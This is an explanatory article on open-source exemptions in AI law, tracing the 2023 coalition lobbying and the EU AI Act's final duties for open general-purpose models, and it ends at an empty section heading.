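# Open-source exemptions in AI legislation and the coalition that sought them in the EU AI Act

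## Why AI laws raise the question of an open-source exemption

An open-source exemption in an AI law frees developers from some of the law's duties if they publish their models for anyone to download. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts open-source models from several obligations unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. Six organisations had asked for special treatment of open source in July 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the text. They were GitHub, a platform for sharing code; Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets; EleutherAI, a research organisation that began as a group of volunteers; Creative Commons, known for its copyright licences; LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data; and Open Future, a European think tank. American legislators have since faced similar requests.

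### Models, weights, data and code

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developers choose an architecture, which fixes how the model's parameters fit together, and then train the model with an algorithm that adjusts the parameters' values, called weights, until the outputs reflect patterns in the training data. Running the model takes more code, and the model and this code make up an AI system. European lawmakers at first wrote rules only for systems, and much of the later dispute concerned their decision to regulate models as well.

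Anyone who has the source code of an ordinary program can usually explain and reproduce its behaviour, but they can learn much less from a model's weights. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the joint paper of the six organisations, explains that a model's behaviour also depends on the training data, the training code and the tests that guided its developers, none of which is visible in the finished product.

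Developers give the public access to models in different ways. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to themselves, and customers used the models through the companies' servers. A company that does this can log requests, refuse some of them, and change or switch off the model at any time. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online, and whoever downloads them can run the model on their own machines and train it further at a fraction of the original cost. Open-source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share, though its advocates disagree about how much data and code a developer must publish for a model to count as open source. EleutherAI's releases are close to fully open. It has published an 800-gigabyte training dataset, its training software, and a family of 16 models with 154 snapshots of each taken during training. Many open-weight models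 are less open. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues note in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) that the licences for these models often do not meet the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software.

*Untangling AI Openness* (2026), by the legal scholars and engineer Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that the words "open" and "closed" mislead legislators. It divides AI into eight components, including computing hardware, data, source code, weights and operating records. Each can be more or less open, with different consequences for safety and competition. The AI Act is, in its view, one of the laws that oversimplify openness. For the dispute over exemptions, though, the weights matter most, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

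### Control after release

Product-safety law places duties on whoever puts a product on the market, and many of those duties make sense only if that provider can still act once the product is in use. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act (reprinted in European Parliament, 2023) followed this model. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to monitor them after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents. The proposal defined a "recall" as any measure aimed at getting the system back from its users.

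A company that runs its model on a server can meet such duties, since a change in one place reaches every customer. But each download of a published model is a complete copy, which its holder can duplicate or alter. A developer who discovers a fault can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one still works. Nobel and colleagues write that after release, developers cannot enforce safeguards, patch the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses. Other developers adapted EleutherAI's language model GPT-J to Spanish and German, while criminals used it to build WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails. EleutherAI had no technical means of stopping the criminal use while allowing the Spanish and German adaptations.

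*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) measured this trade-off by using public information to score ten developers against twelve requirements in Parliament's draft. Developers with open releases did well on disclosing data and computing resources, where EleutherAI got 19 points out of 20. Those with restricted releases did better on deployment duties, where Google's PaLM 2 got 11 out of 12. The researchers advised the EU to consider stronger deployment duties for those who bring models to market.

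Open-source advocates argue that the law should not hold developers responsible for what they cannot control. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, objects that policy proposals too often assume that a single company develops a product, distributes it and controls its use. He argues that each party's duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls. In *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation* (2023), the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, wanted responsibility to shift from developers to those who profit on the market. Advocates also argue that publication has safety benefits. For example, when the Lensa app turned women's photographs into sexualised pictures, a reporter was able to search the open LAION dataset used to train its image model and find images that encouraged this.

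People who worry mainly about misuse argue instead that an exemption before release would remove the most important check. If nobody can withdraw a model after release, the period before it is the last chance to test the model, add safeguards or decide not to publish it.

The disagreement is partly about where danger comes from. If harm depends mainly on how someone deploys a model, as Slater maintains, it is reasonable to regulate the deployer. If a capable model is dangerous in almost any hands, the deployer may be a criminal who will ignore the law, which leaves only the publisher to regulate. The argument from lost control excuses a developer from monitoring and recalling copies on other people's computers. Both sides could accept that it does not cover testing or documenting a model before release, when the developer still has full control of it. To oppose testing and documentation duties,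 open-source developers need a separate argument, about cost or about how much risk their models pose.

### Precedents in European software law

The coalition could point to open-source exemptions in other EU laws and proposals. The 2019 Copyright Directive created an expectation that online platforms would filter their users' uploads, but it expressly exempted platforms for developing open-source software, such as GitHub. In 2022 the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and a new Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for damage from defective products. Both proposals included open-source exemptions and were still under negotiation in mid-2023.

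EleutherAI and its co-signatories found the same pattern in the two pending laws. Both exempted supply outside a commercial transaction, and both exempted development, even when the developers worked for a corporation. A manufacturer who built an open-source component into a product had to make the product compliant and had no right to demand help from the component's developers. The copyright exemption fits this pattern only loosely, since it protects the places where developers collaborate and has little to do with faulty products.

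Lawmakers kept most of the pattern when they enacted both laws in October 2024. Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), open-source software falls within the rules only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Signs of such activity include:

- a price for the software, or for technical support beyond the recovery of costs;
- a platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services;
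- a demand for users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability;
- donations that exceed the costs of the work.

Funding from companies does not by itself make a project commercial, and a component counts as commercial only if its original maker monetises it. However, lawmakers did create separate, lighter duties for unpaid software. These apply to "open-source software stewards", which are foundations and other bodies that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use.

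The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, treats software as a product subject to no-fault liability and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An open licence therefore does not exempt a company that supplies an AI system as part of its business.

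These laws have two weaknesses as precedents for AI. First, they depend on whether the software is supplied for money, which is a poor guide to danger because a model that a wealthy company gives away may be as capable as one it sells. Second, they make the manufacturer responsible for components that other people wrote. This can work for source code, which the manufacturer can read before using it. But a firm that builds on someone else's model cannot tell how the model will behave by reading its weights. The firm needs information about data and testing that only the original developer has, so a rule that excuses the developer from all cooperation suits models less well than it suits ordinary software.

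### The three drafts of mid-2023

The Commission's draft of April 2021 barely addressed models. It banned certain practices, required transparency from some systems and set its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. It had no open-source exemption, but a developer who only published a model hardly needed one, because the duties began when someone built the model into a regulated system.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, went further in December 2022. Its version covered "general purpose AI systems", including those supplied as pre-trained models for others to adapt, and expressly included open-source software. These systems would have had to meet many of the requirements for high-risk systems. But the Council exempted scientific research and development, which gave open projects some protection.

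Parliament came last, and its committees finished their text on 11 May 2023. In the preceding months, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and OpenAI had released GPT-4. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) describes the text as influenced by those releases. The full chamber adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official record, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

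This was the first draft to contain an open-source exemption. The reasoning was set out in its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles of an EU law. Recital 12a stated that the regulation should not apply to free and open-source AI components unless a provider made them part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Under Recital 12b, developing components collaboratively or posting them on open repositories did not count as placing them on the market. The signs of commercial activity it gave closely resemble those in the Cyber Resilience Act. Recital 12c freed developers from duties towards companies that used their components, but encouraged them to publish model cards and data cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

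Article 2(5e) put the exemption into binding text, but its last sentence removed much of it by excluding foundation models. Parliament defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. They were the models the open-source community most wanted to share. Open Future doubted that the exemption still covered anything except components that do nothing on their own.

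Foundation models instead received their own rules in Article 28b, which applied whether or not the provider used an open-source licence. Before release, a provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets whose sources it had examined for suitability and bias;
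- test the model extensively and secure appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, correctability, safety and cybersecurity throughout its life;
- limit energy use and waste, once technical standards existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems;
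- set up a quality management system, meaning organised procedures for ensuring and recording compliance;
- register the model in an EU database.

The provider also had to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Providers of models for generating text, images, audio or video also had to tell people they were dealing with an AI, put safeguards in place against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. Fines could reach 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover. In their later comparison of the drafts, Bommasani and colleagues observe that Parliament treated all providers of foundation models alike, so that a volunteer group had the same obligations as Google.

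Most of these duties apply before release, so developers can meet them even if they lose control of the model afterwards. The main exception is the requirement for appropriate safety throughout the model's life, because a published model often runs on machines its developer does not control. Open projects were not obviously worse placed than companies to comply. In the June 2023 assessment by Bommasani and colleagues, only the partnership of Hugging Face and BigScience, an open research collaboration, scored at least 75% of the available points. That score somewhat overstates how well open developers met the draft's requirements, because the researchers left out several of the most demanding of the 22 they found, which they could not judge from public information. The coalition mainly objected that volunteers lacked the staff and institutions for such duties.

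It was unclear whether the duties in Article 28b applied to open-source developers. The article covered any provider that made a foundation model available on the market, with or without an open-source licence, but under Recital 12b, posting open-source components on a repository did not count as making them available on the market. Open Future pointed out the conflict on the day of the committee vote. If EleutherAI had uploaded a model to Hugging Face without any commercial activity, it would have had to meet either all of the duties in Article 28b or none of them, depending on the reading.

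## The July 2023 coalition paper and the negotiations that followed

The six organisations published their joint paper on 26 July 2023, six weeks after Parliament's vote. They aimed it at the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the final text of an EU law.

### The signatories and their earlier lobbying

EleutherAI and LAION trained foundation models themselves, so Article 28b threatened their own work. Hugging Face and GitHub mainly hosted other people's work. In mid-2023 Hugging Face held over 250,000 models and GitHub nearly 1.8 million machine-learning projects. Both companies wanted the law to specify that posting a model on their sites did not count as placing it on the market. Creative Commons also objected to Parliament's rule on disclosing copyrighted training material, which it considered unclear and impractical. Open Future,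 a think tank, had no models or platform to protect.

GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which was lobbying on the same law under its own name. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company had represented open-source developers in the debate since 2021 and had recommended a tailored exemption to Parliament. In a Brussels speech on 3 February 2023, its chief executive asked for a broader one, saying that "open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act" (Dohmke, 2023, *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI*). He argued that the burden should fall on those who ship products, because open-source developers are often volunteers without compliance departments. His main example, the image model Stable Diffusion, fitted this description poorly, because two companies had supported it and training it had cost over 500,000 euros.

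By 23 March, Parliament's draft exempted open-source components but denied the exemption to general-purpose models. On 14 April the six organisations, together with Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe, asked the leading negotiators in Parliament to delete that exclusion. In their letter, which Open Future published as *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), they accepted duties for commercially deployed and high-risk systems. Parliament kept the exclusion. In a separate letter, described in Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), LAION asked Parliament to exempt open-source models, "where appropriate", from rules meant for closed models offered as a service.

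The July paper was more moderate. Open Future stressed on the day of publication that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models. Creative Commons acknowledged that open-source AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people.

### Five recommendations and the objections to Article 28b

The coalition asked the negotiators to:

1. define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without a definition;
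2. make clear that developers do not come under the Act by building open-source components together or posting them in public repositories;
3. keep Parliament's proposed AI Office and involve the open-source community in its work;
4. let researchers test systems under limited real-world conditions, for example through public demonstrations, without losing the exemption for research;
5. set proportionate requirements for foundation models.

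The fifth request was a response to Article 28b. EleutherAI and its co-signatories considered its requirement for a quality management system the biggest obstacle. Such a system normally requires a final product, whose purpose determines the standards it must meet, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A volunteer project that publishes a model for research has no final product and no such staff.

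They raised three further practical objections. The article's reference to independent experts might require developers to hire outside auditors, which would be expensive and, for many models, unnecessary. Open projects usually borrow or rent computing clusters, and only a cluster's owner can measure its energy use accurately. EleutherAI added that its cloud providers regarded some of the environmental data as proprietary. Finally, it was unclear who in an informal group would keep documentation for ten years; EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

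The objections about energy data and record-keeping were the strongest, because a volunteer group might be unable to meet those requirements however willing it was. The objection to auditors relied on a strict reading of the draft, which mentioned independent experts only as an example of a suitable method. The coalition also pointed out, correctly, that outsiders can examine open models more easily than closed ones, but this does not ensure that anyone examines a model before its release. The draft allowed providers to experiment with ways of meeting the quality management requirement, which might have made it less demanding.

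EleutherAI illustrated the burden with Pythia, its family of 16 models. Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on two datasets. EleutherAI had published snapshots from the models' training, called checkpoints, which let researchers study how abilities and biases develop. Sixteen models with 154 checkpoints each make 2,464, and the April letter warned of "nearly 2500 registrations" in the EU database. By July EleutherAI counted over 5,000 variations and checkpoints, without giving a breakdown. It argued that each would need its own documentation, testing and reporting, and that it could not carry out such a project again.

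This argument depended on counting every checkpoint as a separate foundation model. Parliament's definition did not mention checkpoints, and a regulator might have accepted one set of documents for the whole family, since the models share an architecture and much of their documentation. But EleutherAI had no assurance of this, and the fines were large. It promised to comply with the final law as well as it could and to publish what compliance cost.

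### The tiered proposal

The coalition proposed to divide the duties in Article 28b into two tiers. The baseline would apply to all foundation models that a provider put into service or made available on the market. It consisted of:

- Article 28b(2a), on identifying, reducing and documenting risks;
- Article 28b(2b), on the suitability and bias of datasets;
- Article 28b(2e), on technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers;
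- Article 28b(4), on the additional duties for generative models.

The remaining duties, including safety throughout the model's life and ten-year record-keeping, would apply to models made available on the market, which in EU law means supplied in the course of a commercial activity. They would also apply to models above a threshold that were put into service without commercial activity. The AI Office would set the threshold and review the requirements periodically.

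The baseline was fairly demanding and even included Article 28b(2a), whose reference to independent experts the coalition had just criticised. The upper tier was harder on small companies than the word "proportionate" suggests, because it applied to any model supplied commercially. A start-up selling a small model would have had to meet every duty in the article, while a non-profit running the same model would have had to meet only the baseline.

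The proposal also had a gap. Under the coalition's second recommendation, posting a model in a public repository would count neither as making it available on the market nor as putting it into service. Together, the two recommendations would exempt non-commercial developers from both tiers if they only uploaded a model, however capable it was. A powerful model that anyone can download is the most important case for people worried about misuse, but the coalition did not discuss it, and Creative Commons later described the proposal as requiring documentation of all models.

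### The autumn negotiations

On 24 October, the negotiators moved towards tiered rules. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, and that stricter duties were to apply mainly to the most powerful ones. Spain, which then chaired the Council, presented a draft on 5 November.

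Five days later, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked to drop the rules on foundation models altogether. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* links this to the concerns of European start-ups such as Mistral, a French developer founded in May 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, had argued that the proposed rules would in effect ban European language models. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, also opposed them.

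France, Germany and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* adds that developers would publish data sheets that included their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. The three governments wanted no sanctions at first. Even they expected developers to publish some documentation, although a code of conduct would have been a weaker basis for it than a law.

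Large American companies were lobbying too. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry and trade associations. The group also obtained position papers in which Microsoft asked member states to delete the references to independent experts and exempt foundation models not placed on the market. Both requests resembled the coalition's, and Microsoft owns GitHub, but the resemblance does not show that they coordinated, since volunteer developers had their own reasons to make the same requests.

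Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, suggested a compromise. It supported binding rules, with the strictest for the most capable models, but proposed that small companies and research non-profits be able to apply for a waiver of certain duties when releasing advanced open-source models. A regulator could then have considered the developer's resources, whereas an automatic exemption would also benefit wealthy companies. However, the application procedure would itself have been a burden for volunteers.

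### The case for no exemptions

David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, opposed any exemption two days before the final round of talks began. In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, Harris (2023) argued that anyone running a model on their own hardware can remove its safeguards, retrain it for abuse and produce unlimited output without supervision. One of his students had installed a version of Meta's Llama 2 with no safeguards on a laptop in 15 minutes, and it answered questions about making bombs from household materials. A developer had also used an EleutherAI model to build GPT-4chan, which produced hate speech and was downloaded more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down.

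Harris wanted to pause new open releases until developers met safety conditions. He also wanted licences for higher-risk models and liability for foreseeable misuse, with some of that liability falling on hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face. But he too supported tiers, and he accepted that many open models pose no threat. He thought nearly all of his proposed rules should apply to closed models as well.

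Harris and the coalition therefore disagreed largely about which models belonged in the higher-risk class. He suggested several criteria, any one of which could put a model in that class, including more than 10^26 operations in training, a training cost above $100,000, and more than 10 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, would have qualified on size alone, although EleutherAI built it for research.

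The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that books, magazines and websites have long described how to build dangerous weapons, and that misinformation is as old as the printing press. It adds that open models might worsen these problems but might also help to solve them. This weakens Harris's bomb example, because he did not compare the model's answers with what a search engine would have found. The argument is less persuasive about sexual deepfakes or personalised fraud, where a model can do things that a book cannot. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) has since renewed the case against exemptions, though with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research.

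Writers concerned about catastrophic risks from AI were divided. One had warned earlier in 2023 that Parliament's draft would cover models as weak as GPT-J, and perhaps anyone who adapted them. This writer thought such rules would hamper European developers and might drive AI companies out of the EU, and that lawmakers should focus on models that crossed thresholds of capability and risk. Others hoped for rules on all sufficiently capable models, with no open-source exemption from the most important safety duties. When reports of a broad exemption appeared in December, one commenter feared that the Act would add bureaucracy while giving only the appearance of safety. Both groups could accept lighter rules for weak models, so the crucial question was whether the Act would exempt the strongest open models.

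On 7 December 2023, Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo (2023) reported in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* that a leaked compromise might exempt open-source models from strict regulation. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quoted a fuller account, in which open models classed as "systemic" would still have to meet the duties for such models. A model would automatically count as systemic if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The institutions announced a deal on 8 December.

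### The five requests and the final Act

The coalition got much of what it had requested, though often in a weaker form.

| Request | What the final Act contains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI components | A recital describes open-source components as software and data, including models, but no article defines "AI component" | Partly met |
| Protect collaborative development and public repositories | A recital says that posting components in an open repository is not in itself monetisation; suppliers of open components have fewer duties towards the firms that use them, but this relief excludes general-purpose models | Partly met |
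| Support an inclusive AI Office | An AI Office within the Commission, and an advisory forum for outside groups with no seat reserved for open source | Largely met |
| Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | An exemption for research and development before release, which still excludes real-world testing | Mostly refused |
| Set proportionate duties for foundation models | Two tiers, with an adjustable threshold, and a further waiver for open models below it | Met, with an addition the coalition had not requested |

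The addition concerns documentation. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that providers of open models without systemic risk need not draw up technical documentation or supply information to downstream providers. The coalition had accepted both duties as part of its baseline, so the Act requires less of a company that markets an open model commercially than the coalition had offered. The same is not true for a volunteer group that only uploads its model, because the coalition's second recommendation would arguably have exempted that group from every duty.

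The Act also regulates closed models more lightly than the coalition had proposed. The coalition's baseline included risk assessment and checks on datasets, but the Act requires neither for ordinary general-purpose models, open or closed.

The signatories reacted differently to the waiver. Creative Commons, in *On Openness & Copyright* (2023), welcomed it as "further breathing room" but noted that the meaning of an open-source licence for AI was still in dispute. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) approved of the tiers, which it found very similar to the coalition's, but objected to the waiver. It argued that the waiver would do little for well-run open projects, which document their models anyway, but would allow open models to be less transparent than closed ones and tempt companies to choose an open licence just to avoid documentation.

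### Who won the exemption

The idea of an exemption reached Parliament before the coalition wrote to it. Open Future found mentions of open source in the amendments proposed by Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, and the March draft already contained an exemption for components. Jordan Maris, then a parliamentary adviser, later wrote in a discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that he "was responsible for creating an exemption for Open Source AI" while working for the EU. In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, Maris (2025) described a young policy adviser who asked "what about open source?" as negotiations were ending, before the release of ChatGPT. He added that those involved had not drafted the exemption precisely enough.

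The Open Source Initiative's *Jordan Maris joins OSI* (2024) confirms that Maris worked on the AI Act as a senior parliamentary adviser. His articles appear on the website of Karen Melchior, a liberal member of Parliament, and one describes negotiations on another law in the Legal Affairs Committee (*Posts by Jordan Maris*). It is reasonable to infer that he worked for Melchior and that his question led to the committee's amendments, but no published document names who drafted them. GitHub had been lobbying since 2021, so its recommendations may also have influenced the text.

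Maris's account explains the exemption for components better than the waiver for models, because Parliament's version had expressly excluded foundation models. Nobody has publicly identified who proposed the waiver. It emerged after France, Germany and Italy blocked the stricter rules, apparently to support local start-ups, as Coulter and colleagues noted. The negotiators most likely offered it to those governments as a concession, but this is an inference from the timing.

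The coalition is more likely to have influenced the tiers, which it had proposed three months before the negotiators adopted them. But it was one of several groups seeking to influence them, including Microsoft, which also wanted rules limited to the most capable models. The coalition probably had less influence on the waiver, although its members' demands in the spring may have made the idea familiar. In December, while the negotiators could still correct the text, Open Future urged them to limit the exemption to AI systems, but they kept the waiver for models.

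## What the AI Act exempts and where the exemption ends

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four provisions that make up the final Act's open-source exemption. Article 2(12) concerns AI systems, Article 25(4) concerns suppliers of components, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) concern general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Recitals 102 to 104 give the reasons and conditions for the exemption.

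### Systems and components

Paragraph 12 of *Article 2* currently exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or have transparency duties under Article 50. Article 50 covers chatbots, whose users must know that they are dealing with an AI, and systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which must mark their output in a machine-readable way. The Act therefore applies to an open-source chatbot but not to an open-source spam filter. A closed spam filter has almost no duties under the Act either, so the exemption for systems changes little in practice.

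Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the company building the system on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools or components under an open licence are exempt, unless the component is a GPAI model. On a literal reading, the developer of an open GPAI model may have to sign such agreements with makers of high-risk systems, even though Article 53(2) exempts it from having to inform everyone else who builds on the model.

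### Duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 gives providers of GPAI models four main duties, and paragraph 2 removes two of them for open models, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Article 54(6) also removes a duty for open models that applies only to providers outside the EU. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
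|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, including training, testing and evaluation results: 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build the model into their systems: 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law: 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content: 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities: 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
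| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere: 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing: 55(1)(a) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks: 55(1)(b) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents: 55(1)(c) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity: 55(1)(d) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

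Lawmakers justified the waiver by arguing that an open release already makes a model transparent. They kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to Recital 104, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer trained the model on or how it respected copyright. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and obey opt-outs by rightsholders who do not want their works mined for data.

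The same reasoning casts doubt on part of the waiver. Article 53(2) lets open developers leave a model's tests undocumented, but the weights reveal just as little about those tests.

Article 55 has no open-source exception. Its duties address a model's potential for harm, which publishing the weights does not reduce. But developers lose control of an open model once they release it, so incident reporting, protection of the weights from theft and the Commission's power to order a recall achieve much less afterwards. Article 55 therefore has to reduce the risks of these models mainly before release.

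### The Commission's tests for an open release

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) interpret the conditions for the exemption. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

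- a limit to non-commercial or research-only use;
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components;
- a user cap, such as a demand for an additional licence above a certain number of monthly users;
- a requirement to obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses.

Under the Commission's test, a licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software does not allow licences to discriminate between fields of use, so a licence with such restrictions can pass the Commission's test without meeting that definition.

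The provider must not monetise the model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103*, monetisation includes charging a price, providing technical support or other services and, as in the Cyber Resilience Act, most uses of personal data. The Center for Data Innovation, in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024), objected that a company would lose the exemption by offering paid support or covering its costs with targeted advertising. The guidelines answer much of this. A company may sell optional support, and even a premium version, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them. It loses the exemption if:

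- users need a paid service to run the model;
- academics use the model free but commercial users must pay;
- the model is available only on the provider's own site, and the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements.

This is a generous reading of a recital that names technical support without distinguishing optional from compulsory purchases, and a court might be stricter.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, information about the model's architecture, and information about its use, including its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into a system. Article 53(1)(b) would have required much of this anyway, so the waiver saves developers less work than the table suggests. They mainly avoid documenting how they trained and evaluated the model. They do not have to publish the training data or code.

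The guidelines also address two of the coalition's requests. A developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is its provider, so hosts such as Hugging Face do not take on the developer's duties. But the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and the coalition wanted the opposite. The legal definition still requires a commercial activity, so a volunteer group might fall outside it. The Commission intends to judge each case separately.

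### Three models measured by training compute

The Commission uses training compute to decide which models the rules cover. Its guide figure for a GPAI model is more than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk. For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines accept this approximation:

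compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm corrects the model, which gives the factor of six.

| Model | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | No | No |
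| OLMo 2 32B | 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The Commission allows estimates an error of 30%, which would not change any of these results.

EleutherAI's Pythia-12B is probably not a GPAI model, so Articles 53 to 55 do not apply to it. This is uncertain because the Commission's guide figure is only indicative, and Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general-purpose. But the Commission changed the figure it first proposed because it decided that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative, as academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission also treats every stage of a model's development as the same model, so EleutherAI does not face the separate paperwork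 for thousands of checkpoints that it feared. This relief comes from rules that apply equally to closed models, not from the open-source exemption.

The exemption helps models such as OLMo 2 32B, which the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released under a permissive licence along with the training data and code. If the release counts as a commercial activity, the institute must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but it doesn't have to write technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model or appoint an EU representative.

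Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does not qualify for the exemption for two reasons. Its training compute is almost four times the threshold for systemic risk, and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The licence alone would disqualify even a much smaller model. All three models came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet any duties they have.

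A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proving, for example with benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced models at the time. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not count in its favour, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must manage. This route therefore suits open-weight developers who use a lot of compute but trail the leaders.

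The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may need this power for distilled models, which are trained to imitate stronger ones, because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the stronger model.

People who modify an open model rarely become its provider under the AI Act. The Commission's indicative threshold for becoming one is using a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so someone who publishes an unsafe version normally takes on none of the duties in Article 55. Only the original developer must still assess the systemic risk, although it does not control the new version.

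### Use restrictions in the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose drafting began in 2024. Under the first two drafts, providers were expected to have acceptable-use policies and prohibit certain uses of their models. The Open Source Initiative, which took part in the drafting, argued that this would force developers to choose between following the Code and remaining open source. It also called the restrictions unenforceable, since anyone who downloaded a model could ignore or remove them.

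OpenForum Europe raised its objections after the first draft, saw no improvement in the second, and then wrote to the chairs of the drafting groups together with like-minded organisations. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, met both objections. According to OpenForum Europe, providers could now answer "none exists" to the question about a use policy on the transparency form, and a measure against copyright infringement by users no longer applied to open-source models.

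Closed developers also benefited. Asked about this in an online discussion, Jordan Maris of the Open Source Initiative said that use policies had become optional for all GPAI models, although an exemption for open source would have been enough. He thought such policies made sense for models offered as a service but not for models that people run on their own machines. The change to the transparency form mattered little for open models without systemic risk, which the Act already exempted from that documentation, but more for the most capable open models, which have to provide it.

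The final Code partly restored the copyright measure. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* notes that developers must prohibit copyright infringement in their acceptable-use policies. Open-source developers can instead warn users in the model's documentation, which leaves the licence unrestricted.

### Open-washing

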